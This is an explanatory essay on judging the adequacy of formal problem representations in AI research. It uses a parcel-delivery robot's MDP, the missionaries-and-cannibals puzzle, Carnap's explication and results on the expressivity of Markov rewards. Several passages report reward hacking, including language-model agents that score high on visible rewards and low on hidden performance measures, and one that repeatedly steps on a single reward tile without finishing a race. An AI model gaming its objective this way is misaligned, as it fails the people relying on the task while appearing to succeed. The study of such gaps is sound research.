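# How to judge whether a formal representation of a problem is adequate in AI research

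## What is a formal representation of a problem, and where can it lose part of the problem?

A formal representation of a problem is a mathematical or coded object that stands for an informal problem, which is the problem as people understand it before anyone writes it in mathematics or code. Research in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on these representations. A reward function assigns a number to each step of a learning system's behaviour. A target variable is the quantity that a statistical model learns to predict. A test suite is a set of automatic checks that a program must pass. A formal definition, say of "agent" or "harm", gives a theorist something to prove theorems about. A formal representation is adequate if it is fit to stand for the informal problem for a stated purpose.

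Whoever writes a formal representation has to choose which parts of the problem to keep. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) describes these choices for mathematical optimisation, where a modeller reduces a real decision to a decision variable (what the decision-maker can set), an objective (what to maximise or minimise) and constraints (which settings are permissible). In one of its examples, a model of public transport represents a bus only by its capacity, route and fuel level. A model that kept every detail would be as unwieldy as the world, so an omission is a fault only when it leaves out something people wanted from the solution.

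Suppose a company wants a robot that delivers parcels in its office building "quickly and without bothering people". Most people who work there would understand the request and could say when the robot had failed, but the robot's software needs something more explicit.

### The parcel robot as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a decision-making system, the agent, learns by acting and receiving rewards. Its standard model of a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) builds the MDP from states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. The designer of the parcel robot can leave out part of the problem when specifying any of these.

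A state describes the current situation. For the robot, it might contain its position on the floor plan, its battery level and the parcels on board. A state is "Markov" if it and the current action contain everything relevant to predicting the next state and reward, so that earlier history adds nothing. In Bista's example, a camera image without the robot's velocity fails this requirement, because two identical images can lead to different outcomes. Because the requirement concerns only prediction, a state can meet it while leaving out the people in the building. If office workers always step aside, the robot's next position depends only on its present position and its move, so the model predicts every trip correctly. But the robot cannot learn to slow down near a person, because the state does not record whether anyone is there. Adding people to the state helps only when the robot's sensors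 can detect them. As *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot* (2018) points out, an agent in practice receives a partial observation of the state, and someone standing behind a door will not be in it.

The actions are the moves open to the agent. The designer may list "forward", "back", "left", "right" and "wait", and forget that a considerate courier would also announce itself or leave a parcel at reception. Training cannot then produce that behaviour. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) uses a similar case to show that harm can arise even when the objective is sound. Self-driving cars in Boston were instructed not to run into obstacles, and they stopped when seagulls in front of them would not move. Their software lacked the information that they could edge forward, startle the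 birds and drive on, and engineers added it later.

Transition probabilities give, for each state and action, the chance of each possible next state. In a small grid world that Bista describes, the command "right" might move a robot right with probability 0.8 and make it slip up or down with probability 0.1 each. If the parcel robot's designer estimates these probabilities from trial runs at night, the estimates describe an empty building, and the model assigns no chance to somebody stepping out of a lift. In a standard MDP, the probabilities also stay fixed over time, but in the office they will change as staff get used to the robot. After a month, some will hold doors open for it and others will avoid its corridor.

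The designer uses the reward function to define what counts as success. Suppose the robot earns 50 points for a delivery and loses 1 point for every step. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses these numbers as the default in a suite of small test environments, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the same penalty of 1 per step to encourage short paths. The step penalty represents "quickly". If the route through the open-plan office takes 10 steps and the route round the back takes 16, then without discounting the first earns 40 points and the second 34, so a well-trained robot goes through the office every time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes the general pattern, in which an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may give no weight to the rest. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving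 a box will probably knock over a vase in its way.

The obvious fix is to add a penalty for bothering people, but the designer must then decide how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a disturbance. The original request left this open, and nobody in the company has specified it. If three people sit along the office route and each disturbance subtracts 1 point, the office route still wins by 37 to 34. The robot takes the longer way only when the penalty exceeds 2 points per disturbance, equivalent to two steps of delay. The designer could avoid choosing a penalty by instead imposing a constraint, for instance that the robot must keep a metre away from everyone. But Laufer and colleagues observe that optimal solutions tend to lie right at the edge of a constraint, and this robot would keep passing people at exactly a metre. Nor can "without bothering people" be the whole objective, because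 the robot would bother people least by never leaving the mailroom. Laufer and colleagues give the similar example of a car, which is safest when parked.

The return is the total of the rewards along one course of events. Designers usually multiply a reward that comes t steps later by γᵗ, where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and one step per second, a harm worth 100 points that occurs 500 steps from now, a little over eight minutes away, subtracts about 0.66 of a point from the return, which is less than the penalty for a single second of delay. Designers may choose a γ below 1 without believing that later harm matters less, because it also keeps the return finite in tasks without an end and gives the standard algorithms their convergence guarantees, as Bista explains. Harm that occurs after the horizon, the point at which an episode stops, has no weight at all.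 Leike and colleagues end every episode after at most 100 steps. If the parcel robot's episode ends at delivery, a parcel left in front of a fire door counts as a success, regardless of what happens in the corridor an hour later.

A policy, written π, is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly with some randomness. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected discounted return:

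J(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, R is the reward function, and E denotes the average over starting states, the policy's own random choices and the transition probabilities. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on automatic reward design, notes that R is the only task-specific signal in this objective. If R omits "without bothering people", no other term accounts for it. The average can also hide how disturbances are distributed among people. Discounting aside, a robot that disturbs the same receptionist twenty times gets the same total penalty as one that disturbs twenty people once each.

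### Why nobody hears about the loss

Once the designer has written the MDP, all later work is based on it. The training algorithm searches for a policy with a high J(π), a proof that the algorithm converges is a proof about J(π), and the chart of the robot's progress plots an estimate of J(π). If R contains no term for annoyance, a robot that interrupts forty meetings a day can score the same as one that interrupts none, and the proof holds for both. An engineer could check all of this work line by line and find no error, because it is correct for the MDP as written.

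Ordinary testing catches some omissions and misses others. Saisubramanian and colleagues say that side effects are relatively easy to identify when they stop an agent from completing its task, but typically difficult to identify at design time when they harm the surroundings and leave the task intact. If a delivery robot startles people but arrives on time, its log will show no problem, whereas somebody will investigate if it gets stuck in a crowd and misses its deliveries. Better sensors alone do not solve this, because, as Saisubramanian and colleagues note, the agent may detect a scratch it has made on a wall and still have no information that a scratch is undesirable.

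Leike and colleagues have a notation for this situation. Each of their environments has a reward function R, which the agent receives, and a performance function R\*, which the agent does not receive and which captures what the designers want. In one environment, a box is in the way of the goal the agent is rewarded for reaching. R contains nothing about the box, while R\* subtracts 5 points if the agent leaves the box against a wall and 10 if the agent leaves it in a corner, where nobody can move it back. The researchers can measure the gap between R and R\* because they wrote both. They say that in real cases R\* exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for, and neither the agent nor the designer has access to it.

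Later experiments found large gaps between visible and hidden rewards. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the environments to text and ran language models in them. In a tomato-watering task, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the visible reward and 3.41 on the hidden one. The prompts withheld the goal of each task, so part of such gaps may arise because the models didn't know what the designers wanted. Results from a boat-race task partly support this explanation. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, though a sister model that reasons at length before acting reached 48.42 without being told. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) applies the same split between visible reward and hidden performance to office-like tasks such as a database migration. All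 these studies depend on an R\* that somebody wrote down in advance, which the parcel company lacks.

A common way to set up reward design, which *MLREF* follows, adds a separate fitness function that evaluates the policy resulting from each candidate reward. The company might score each trained robot with a staff survey. This improves on using R alone, since the survey can pick up annoyance that R ignores. But the fitness function is also a formal representation that someone has to write, and it can leave out part of the problem too, as a staff survey leaves out visitors.

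### When leaving something out does no harm

A model can differ from the building and still be adequate. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of driving to a new destination in a familiar town. A driver who knows all the bike paths will still plan without them, because cars cannot use them and the route comes out the same. The simpler map preserves the relative value of the options. The parcel robot's state can leave out the colour of the carpet for the same reason.

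This test can miss important details because it measures value according to the reward function. If R contains nothing about annoyance, and people never block the robot's way, then deleting every person from the state also leaves all values unchanged, and the deletion looks as harmless as deleting the carpet. Researchers therefore have to return to the informal problem and ask whether restoring the detail would change which behaviour people prefer. The answer also depends on the purpose of the representation. Laufer and colleagues mention a delivery company that assumes its trucks use a fixed amount of fuel per mile. That assumption is probably good enough for choosing between two similar roads, but less so when one of them has a traffic light at every corner.

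*On some Foundational Aspects of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021) says that models abstract away details that are irrelevant "or believed to be irrelevant". The finished model looks the same in both cases, and also when the modeller leaves out a relevant detail in bad faith. Laufer and colleagues imagine a shirt company that minimises the cost of its textiles and so switches to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The modeller may not have known about the conditions, or may have deliberately left them out. The optimisation problem is identical either way, so only outside evidence about what the modeller knew and intended can show which happened.

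### Proxies, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

A system that optimises an incomplete representation is often optimising a proxy objective, which is an objective used in place of the one people care about. For example, points for fast delivery are a proxy for good delivery, and a staff survey would be a better one.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the formal objective while failing to solve the informal problem. In Çağatan and Zhao's boat race, which rewards an agent for stepping on arrow tiles around a track, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto one tile to collect the reward and then stepped back, never completing the circuit.

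Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once it becomes a target. The number of complaints at reception may be a decent guide to annoyance as long as nobody is trying to reduce it. But a robot trained to minimise complaints can do well by parking in front of the reception desk, which stops people from complaining without making them less annoyed.

### Four questions about adequacy

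Calling a formal representation adequate can mean any of four things, and the parcel robot's representation can be adequate in one sense but not in another.

A representation can lose part of a problem because its formalism cannot express that part. A formalism is a family of representations that share a form, such as all reward functions that depend only on the current state and action. Suppose staff will tolerate one interruption a day but not two. A reward of this kind cannot single out the second interruption unless the state records the first. Abel and Ho recount a proof that some divisions of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones cannot be expressed by any such reward.

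A particular instance can omit or understate something that the formalism is able to express. The formalism may allow a penalty for disturbing people, while the reward function the designer wrote has no such penalty, or has one equal to the penalty for half a second of delay. A richer formalism does not fix this. Somebody has to compare this reward function with what people in the building want.

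A formal representation that seems adequate may fail when a system optimises for it more strongly. For example, a penalty for each person a robot's camera detects nearby may work well if the robot follows a fixed route. A robot that searches widely for high-scoring behaviour may find that it can avoid the penalty by facing the wall as it passes people. Çağatan and Zhao trained open-weight models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters directly on the visible reward and found that the gap between visible and hidden reward widened. They attribute this to the models learning locally rewarding habits before finding the safe alternative, so the result does not show that a more thorough search would have done worse.

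The code may not match the formal representation. For example, the designer may have the right formula on paper but write a program that adds a penalty where it should subtract it. Milder mismatches are routine. Leike and colleagues define their environments without discounting, but the agents they trained discount future rewards as an optimisation trick, so those agents maximise a slightly different objective from the one the environments define.

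## What did early AI research and philosophy require of a good representation?

*Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) gives one of the oldest explicit sets of criteria for a good representation. McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that stores its knowledge as sentences in formal logic and acts once it can prove that a strategy will reach its goal. Because such a program can use only what its sentences express, they separated the "epistemological" part of intelligence, which represents the world in a form from which solutions follow, from the "heuristic" part, which finds the solutions. They thought most AI research until then had focused on the heuristic part.

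### Three kinds of adequacy

A representation is metaphysically adequate if the part of the world under study could have that structure without contradicting any relevant fact. For example, describing the world as particles that exert forces on one another is metaphysically adequate.

A representation is epistemologically adequate for a person or machine if they can use it in practice to state the facts they actually have. A description of the world as particles fails this test, because nobody can write "John is at home" as a list of positions and velocities. McCarthy and Hayes also give the example of a gas. Physicists derive the general laws of gases by treating them as particles, but people know only the pressure and temperature of a particular sample.

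A representation is heuristically adequate if its language can express the reasoning a solver goes through to reach a solution. McCarthy and Hayes call this third concept tentative and do little with it.

Their main example of a representation that passes the first test but fails the second treats the world as a network of automata, simple machines whose next state depends on their present state and the signals they receive. The network is useful for theory, for instance in defining "can": a person can bring about a result if some sequence of that person's outputs would lead to it, whatever the person will actually do. But an automaton that represented one person's knowledge might need 2 to the power of 10¹⁰ states, and McCarthy and Hayes point out that we never know anyone well enough to list their internal states. Ordinary language is better suited to expressing the facts people tell each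 other, though it is also inadequate for some knowledge, such as how to recognise a particular face.

They object on the same ground to attaching a numerical probability to every statement. People ordinarily lack the information to assign these probabilities, so a formalism that requires them is epistemologically inadequate. The MDP for the parcel robot requires many such numbers, but its designer may know only that staff "usually step aside". Designers can now estimate the transition probabilities from trial runs, which weakens the objection for that part of the model. But trial runs cannot determine the penalty for a disturbance, which the company never specified.

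All three criteria concern what a language is able to express, and leave open whether anyone has written the right rule in it.

### How representation changes the difficulty of a problem

In a puzzle that AI researchers have used for decades, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The cannibals will eat the missionaries if they outnumber them on either bank or in the boat. Amarel's *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* (1968) reformulated the puzzle five times, each version easier to solve than the last.

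In Amarel's first formal version, every person has a name and passengers board the boat one at a time. Even if we count only the moments between crossings, the six people and the boat can each be on either bank, which gives 2⁷ = 128 arrangements. But the puzzle's rules depend only on how many people of each kind are in each place. Amarel therefore replaced the names with the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the task is to get from (3, 3, 1) to (0, 0, 0). With N people of each kind, there are 2(N + 1)² states, or 32 for the original puzzle. With nine of each kind, there are 200 states, compared with 524,288 if each person is named.

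Amarel also removed the rule that missionaries must not be outnumbered in the boat. If both banks are safe and some but not all of the missionaries are on the left, then each bank has at least as many missionaries as cannibals. Since the two groups are the same size overall, the numbers on each bank must be equal. So in every safe state, the missionaries are all on the left, all on the right, or equal in number to the cannibals on each bank. Amarel checked the possible moves between these states and found that none puts an outnumbered missionary in the boat. The solver can therefore drop the rule, along with the intermediate steps of loading and unloading.

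Further changes use regularities in the problem. Reversing a valid schedule and exchanging the banks gives another valid schedule, which halves the depth of the search. When Amarel drew the states as a grid, the permitted ones formed a letter Z, and he could define long moves along and between its strokes. A solver needs at most three of these moves to reach the answer, whatever the number of people. He reports that people solved the puzzle much more easily on the grid, though he gives no measurements. Part of the reason may be the sixth crossing, where the only available move is for a missionary and a cannibal to row back together. People tend not to consider this move, which looks like a retreat.

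All these versions of the puzzle have the same solution, but they require different amounts of searching. Amarel concludes that, in general, the modeller should look for the coarsest elements that can still express the rules in the detail the problem needs. Descriptions built from very small elements can express any condition, but they produce astronomical numbers of states.

### Adding a bridge or a leak

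The coarsest representation of a problem may be a poor representation of a slightly different one. In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, a section of a 1980 paper, McCarthy imagines someone who hears the puzzle and suggests walking upstream to a bridge, which the puzzle doesn't mention. When told there is no bridge, this person proposes a helicopter, and then complains that the boat might leak or lack oars. Adding a bridge and a leak would not contradict the puzzle's text, but it would make Amarel's three numbers the wrong representation.

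McCarthy proposed a form of reasoning called "circumscription", in which the program assumes that the only relevant objects are those whose existence follows from the stated facts and common knowledge. This avoids having to list everything that is absent, which would be endless. The program withdraws the assumption if it later receives a conflicting fact. Circumscription works as a rule of inference in a puzzle about crossing a river, but for somebody at a real river, McCarthy says, the result is only a hypothesis.

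McCarthy (2003) turned this point into a criterion in *Elaboration Tolerance*. A representation is elaboration tolerant to the extent that one can add new facts to it "without having to start all over". Ideally one just adds sentences, as people do in English. He lists about twenty variants of the puzzle as tests. In Amarel's version, every move takes one or two people across with the boat, so adding a bridge, which people can cross without the boat, forces the programmer to rewrite the rule for moves. A leak is harder to add if someone must bail while another person rows, because the three numbers do not represent what anyone does during a crossing. If only one missionary and one cannibal can row, the programmer has to distinguish between individuals again, which Amarel's version had stopped doing.

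In the situation calculus, a logic in which each action leads from one situation to another, the bridge can be added just by writing more sentences. But the leak would be hard to represent in some versions of this logic, and McCarthy says he does not know how to write a version that tolerates all or even most of his variants. Elaboration tolerance was therefore a research goal that no formalism he described had reached.

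Some additions to a problem break its representation without any visible sign. In one version of the missionaries and cannibals problem, three missionaries and three cannibals cross a river in a boat that holds three. If two more missionaries join them, a programmer might just change a 3 to a 5. But when three missionaries and three cannibals are on the left bank and two missionaries are on the right, one missionary and two cannibals can cross with both banks safe before and after, while the missionary is outnumbered in the boat. Amarel's proof that the rule against being outnumbered in the boat was redundant relied on equal numbers of missionaries and cannibals. A program without that rule will accept the crossing, and nothing in the program records why the rule was safe to drop.

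Amarel's version can handle changes to the quantities he made parameters. For N people of each kind and a boat that holds k, his usual route works whenever k is at least (N + 1)/2. A boat for three can therefore carry five missionaries and five cannibals across, and his paper gives the schedule of eleven crossings. Decades later, McCarthy listed his variants in English and wrote that four of each could cross in such a boat but not five. He added a correction after Joohyung Lee showed that five could. McCarthy could easily state the change in English, but doing so did not help him work out its consequences.

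McCarthy (1988), in *Notes on Elaboration Tolerance*, traced elaboration intolerance to the standard advice to decide which phenomena and concepts to include before formalizing anything. Statisticians are told to choose a sample space first, and decision theory has the same informal stage. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap and the statistician Leonard Savage both wrote about this stage in the 1950s.

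### Carnap on replacing a vague concept with an exact one

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap uses the word "explication" for replacing a vague concept in everyday or early scientific use with an exact one. He sets four requirements for the replacement:

- **Similarity.** People can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, although considerable differences are allowed.
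- **Exactness.** Explicit rules govern the new concept and connect it to a system of other scientific concepts.
- **Fruitfulness.** The new concept helps people to state many general truths, either empirical laws or theorems.
- **Simplicity.** The new concept is as simple as the other three requirements permit.

Carnap's example is the concept of a fish. The word once covered whales and other animals that live in water. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that excludes whales. They accepted a concept less similar to the old one because they could state many more general truths about cold-blooded animals with gills than about all animals that live in water.

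Suppose the parcel company replaces "bothering people" with "coming within one metre of a person". The new definition is exact and simple. Its similarity to the ordinary meaning is doubtful, since it includes cases where a worker walks up to collect a parcel and excludes a robot that beeps from three metres away. Its fruitfulness depends on evidence. If close approaches predicted complaints, lost working time and people's own reports of annoyance, the company would have a reason to keep the definition despite these mismatches.

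Carnap thought an explication could be judged more or less satisfactory than the alternatives but could not be proved correct, because the starting concept is inexact and there is no exact fact for the replacement to match. He expected people to first settle informally, with examples and explanations, which sense of the old word they meant. A company that wants to protect concentration and one that wants to prevent collisions may both talk about "bothering people", but they need different definitions.

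P. F. Strawson objected, in a 1963 volume of essays on Carnap's philosophy, that such a replacement changes the subject. Someone puzzled by an everyday concept wants to understand that concept, and giving them a scientific substitute, he wrote, is like handing a physiology textbook to a person who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. The objection applies to formal work generally. If workers complain that a robot bothers them, and an engineer replies that it never comes within a metre of anyone, the engineer has answered a complaint about distance that the workers didn't make.

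Carnap's reply in the same volume compares natural language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many jobs, and an exact concept to a specialised cutting instrument. People do not object that the instrument is not a pocketknife if it does its particular job better. W. V. Quine had similarly said in *Word and Object* (1960) that an explication need only preserve the functions of the old expression that are worth keeping. On this view, a change of subject is harmless when the functions lost from the old concept do not matter for the task.

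I see no reason in this reply to think the engineer has answered the workers. The reply works where people can agree on what a definition should do, as zoologists could for fish. It is weaker when people disagree about which functions are worth keeping, and the person who writes the definition may not be the one harmed when a function is dropped. Alignment researchers have since proposed further criteria for defining concepts where such a mistake could do harm.

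### Savage's small worlds

Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) describes a decision as a choice among acts whose consequences depend on which state of the world is true. Taken literally, this description requires each state to settle everything that could matter, and a person to choose just once, among plans for a whole life. Savage associates this ideal with the proverb "look before you leap" and notes that it is impossible to follow even when planning a picnic. People instead work with a "small world", in which each state groups together many states of the full, or "grand", world.

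The lumping also affects consequences. A definite outcome in the small world is a gamble in the grand world, because its result depends on details the small world leaves out. In one of Savage's examples, someone going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. A model that lists "owning a bathing suit" and "owning a racket" as the consequences leaves out the location of the picnic. But a buyer who prefers the suit would presumably change their mind if they learned there was no water nearby.

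The finer model can reverse the buyer's choice. Suppose the suit is worth 10 points near water and nothing elsewhere, while the racket is worth 4 anywhere. In the small world, the buyer values the suit at 6 and so buys it. If the chance of being near water is 0.6, the suit's average value is 6, and the suit is the right choice in both models. If the chance is 0.3, the average is 3, and the buyer should choose the racket.

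A small world with correct averages can still lead to worse decisions if it leaves out something the decision-maker could have responded to. In the parcel robot's building, the office route earned 40 points before any penalty for disturbing people, and the route round the back earned 34. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each person it disturbs. Half of its trips are early in the morning, when nobody sits along the office route, and half are at lunchtime, when ten people do. If the state does not include the time of day, the office route averages 35 points and the robot always takes it. If the state includes the time and the reward function stays the same, the robot can take the office route in the morning and the back route at lunchtime, which averages 37.

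The designer could leave out the time of day if the best route were the same at every hour. But to be certain of this, the designer would need the more detailed model they were trying to avoid building, and that model is also a small world. Savage admitted that he could not state criteria for choosing a small world and suspected that the choice depends partly on judgement and experience.

### Adequate for what purpose?

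In *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020), the philosopher of science Wendy Parker argues that a model should be judged by whether people can use it to achieve a given purpose, rather than by how accurately and completely it represents its target overall. Whether they can depends on the users, their methods and the circumstances, as well as on the target. A detailed model of the office can be less adequate than a crude one if it takes a week to run and the company needs a route by this afternoon.

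Parker's view also changes what counts as evidence. A simulation of the parcel robot might reproduce last month's delivery times almost perfectly. That supports using it to predict delivery times but gives little support for using it to predict annoyance, because a simulation with no people in it could match them equally well.

Stating the purpose helps to settle conflicts between the other criteria, such as the one between similarity and simplicity in the one-metre rule. The company can bring the rule closer to what people mean by "bothering" by exempting workers who approach the robot, adding a penalty for noise and treating meeting rooms separately, but each addition makes the definition longer. Each new yes-or-no detail in the state can also double the number of states, so ten can multiply it by 1,024, whereas Amarel wanted a small search space.

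Exactness conflicts with epistemological adequacy when an exact representation requires numbers that nobody has. The reward function must include a penalty for a disturbance, so the designer picks a number, which later readers may mistake for a fact about the staff. A ranking of a few sample trips would be less exact but closer to what the staff could tell the designer.

Fitness for one purpose conflicts with elaboration tolerance. Amarel's three numbers suit the original puzzle because they omit details it does not need, but McCarthy's variants need those details. As a partial solution, Amarel suggested first translating the verbal problem into a fine-grained language that can express many problems, then leaving the problem-solving system to find a coarser version. *Abstraction as a Form of Elaboration Tolerance* follows a similar idea, using an interactive theorem prover to relate two well-known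 representations of the puzzle so that abstraction helps in finding solutions. With this approach, the parcel company would keep a detailed description of people, noise and times of day, and derive a small MDP from it for each building. If the company then sold the robot to a hospital, it would have to add sleeping patients to the description before deriving a new MDP for the wards.

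## Can the chosen kind of objective express the task at all?

A company that derives a new MDP for each building assumes that some reward function can express what it wants from the robot. Reinforcement learning makes the same assumption about goals in general. In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, proposed the "reward hypothesis", on which "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of the single-number rewards an agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if this is true, and if intelligence is, as McCarthy held, the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

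The hypothesis is a claim about expressivity, the range of tasks or preferences that a formalism can express. If no reward function can express a task, choosing the reward values more carefully will not help. To test the claim, researchers need a way to describe tasks without using rewards.

### Three ways to describe a task

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward function she writes. Alice can describe her task in three ways. She can divide the deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable. She can partially order policies, with some great, some good, some to avoid, and no opinion about the rest. Or she can rank sequences of events of a fixed length, for example by asking Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that,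 to reach a halfway point within twenty.

These descriptions can specify more than a goal. In a small grid with a goal square and a fire square, "reach the goal quickly" identifies the best behaviour but does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the start.

A reward function "realises" a task in an environment if the expected returns from the starting state satisfy the task's constraints. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues define this in two ways. The strict definition requires the acceptable policies to be exactly the optimal ones. The looser one allows acceptable policies to differ in return, as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable policy. Both definitions assume a fixed environment and discount factor, and a Markov reward, which cannot depend on earlier history.

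### A task that no Markov reward can state

Suppose the parcel robot travels round a loop made of an east corridor and a west corridor. It passes through them in turn whatever it does, and in each one it can keep left or right. The staff don't mind which side it uses, but they want it to use the same side in both corridors so that they know where to walk.

There are four deterministic policies. Write LL for keeping left in both corridors, LR for left in the east and right in the west, and so on. LL and RR are acceptable, and LR and RL are not. If the robot starts in the east corridor, its visits there carry a total discounted weight of c = 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, and its visits to the west corridor carry d = γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …. These weights are the same for all four policies, because the robot's choice of side does not affect where it goes next. The returns are therefore:

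V(LL) = c·R(east, left) + d·R(west, left)

V(RR) = c·R(east, right) + d·R(west, right)

V(LR) = c·R(east, left) + d·R(west, right)

V(RL) = c·R(east, right) + d·R(west, left)

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL). If both acceptable policies had a higher return than both unacceptable ones, the left-hand sum would be larger than the right-hand sum, which is impossible. So no Markov reward realises this task, even in the looser sense.

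The designer can see the problem by trying some numbers. Suppose the designer counts one trip round the loop without discounting and gives 1 point for keeping left in each corridor. LL scores 2, the mixed policies score 1 each, and RR scores 0. If the designer also gives 1 point for keeping right in each corridor, all four policies score 2.

The same equation shows how the two versions of "realises" differ. Suppose the staff object only to RR. A reward of 1 point for each left still gives the three acceptable policies higher returns than RR, so the looser version is satisfied. The strict version can't be satisfied, because if LL, LR and RL all have the same return, then by the equation RR must have it too.

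Abel and colleagues use the mirror image of the corridor task, where the agent must choose a different action in each of two states, and show that changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor does not make the task expressible. They also mention a grid world where the agent may walk in any direction but must always walk in the same one. Part of their argument gives a quick test for such cases. An agent can always turn a policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without lowering its return. So if a reward realises a set of acceptable policies, the agent must be able to get from any acceptable policy to any other by single changes that stay inside the set. LL and RR differ in both corridors, so every route between them goes through LR or RL, which are unacceptable.

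They prove that, for each of the three ways of describing a task, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can realise. Abel and Ho restate this as true of any finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with one state and two actions, for example, a reward function can pick out the first action, the second, or both.

Some failures are less interesting than the one in the corridors. Abel and colleagues also describe a task that demands a particular action in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can make the return depend on what the agent would have done there, but few designers would want that.

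### Adding memory, and what it costs

The usual fix is to add memory to the state. If the state records which side the robot kept to in the last corridor, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the robot keeps to that side again. The reward then depends only on the current state and action, and a robot that always keeps left and a robot that always keeps right both get the maximum reward.

Adding this memory turns the two corridors into four states, plus a starting state in which there is nothing to remember. Recording the last twenty choices would multiply the number of states by 2²⁰, which is more than a million. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the whole history are a reasonable target for learning. The designer must also know what to record, since remembering the last side doesn't help if staff will tolerate only one interruption a day. The robot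 needs access to the memory too. If only the reward program has it, the robot will receive different rewards for what looks like the same step, and learning algorithms that assume a Markov reward will lose their guarantees.

### An algorithm that finds the reward, if there is one

If a task and its environment are fully specified, a program can decide whether a suitable Markov reward exists. A policy's return is the sum, over states and actions, of each reward times the expected discounted number of times the policy collects it. These visit counts do not depend on the rewards, so the program can calculate them first, leaving a set of linear constraints on the unknown rewards.

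For a set of acceptable policies, the constraints require all of them to have the same return. Each must also have a higher return, by some margin ε, than its unacceptable neighbours, which are the unacceptable policies that differ from it in a single state. Checking the neighbours is enough, because improving any other unacceptable policy would eventually produce one of them. If the program can make ε positive, it outputs the reward function, and if it can't, no such reward function exists.

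Abel and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time if rewards can be any number. They also show that a version restricted to rewards of 0 and 1 is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast general method for it. In practice, the larger obstacle is the input, because Alice has to supply the transition probabilities and a list of the acceptable policies. An environment with 20 states and 3 actions has 3²⁰ deterministic policies, about 3.5 billion.

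In their first experiment, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting and ran the algorithm on them. The standard setting had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and two acceptable policies. In nearly all settings, no reward could express some of the sets. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. It was clearly higher under the looser definition.

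This shows that failures are common among random tasks, but a random set of policies is a poor guide to what designers want. Four states and three actions give 81 policies, and only 8 of the other 80 differ from a given policy in just one state. Nine out of ten random pairs therefore fail the quick test described above in any environment. Real tasks usually have more structure, though the corridor task also has plenty of structure and still fails.

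A second experiment used the grid with the fire. An agent's move slipped sideways with probability 0.35, and the two acceptable policies were very cautious. Under both, an agent next to the fire moved at right angles to the direction it needed to go and relied on slipping to make progress. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of these policies when given the reward the program had constructed. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the constructed reward, because that reward contains a great deal of knowledge about the desired policies.

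They also prove that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even if no single reward function works in both. In their example, an action that keeps the agent in place in one environment moves it away in the other, so the designer would have to reward opposite places. The proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. In this example, rewarding the required actions themselves would work in both environments.

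### Which preferences fit a reward?

Bowling and colleagues start from outcomes instead of policies. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. They prove that a Markov reward can represent such a preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory.

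Completeness requires ranking every pair of options, though a pair may be ranked as equally good. A manager violates it if she cannot say whether a late delivery is worse than a disturbed meeting, but does not think they are equally bad either. The axiom does not settle the ethical dispute over whether some values are incomparable in this way.

Transitivity rules out cyclic preferences. Suppose three departments vote on the robot's route. The first ranks the routes office, back, basement; the second ranks them back, basement, office; and the third ranks them basement, office, back. By two votes to one, the office route beats the back route, the back route beats the basement route, and the basement route beats the office route. Although each department's ranking is consistent, the company's preference is cyclic, so no assignment of returns can reproduce it.

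Independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. A limit on an average can violate this. Suppose the company wants the most points it can get while allowing at most one disturbance per trip on average. The office route earns 40 points but disturbs two people, which exceeds the limit, so the company prefers the back route, which earns 34 and disturbs nobody. Now suppose that on half of all days, chosen at random, the robot stays in the mailroom, earning nothing and disturbing nobody. The office plan then averages 20 points and one disturbance, which is within the limit, while the back plan averages 17 points, so the company now prefers the office plan.

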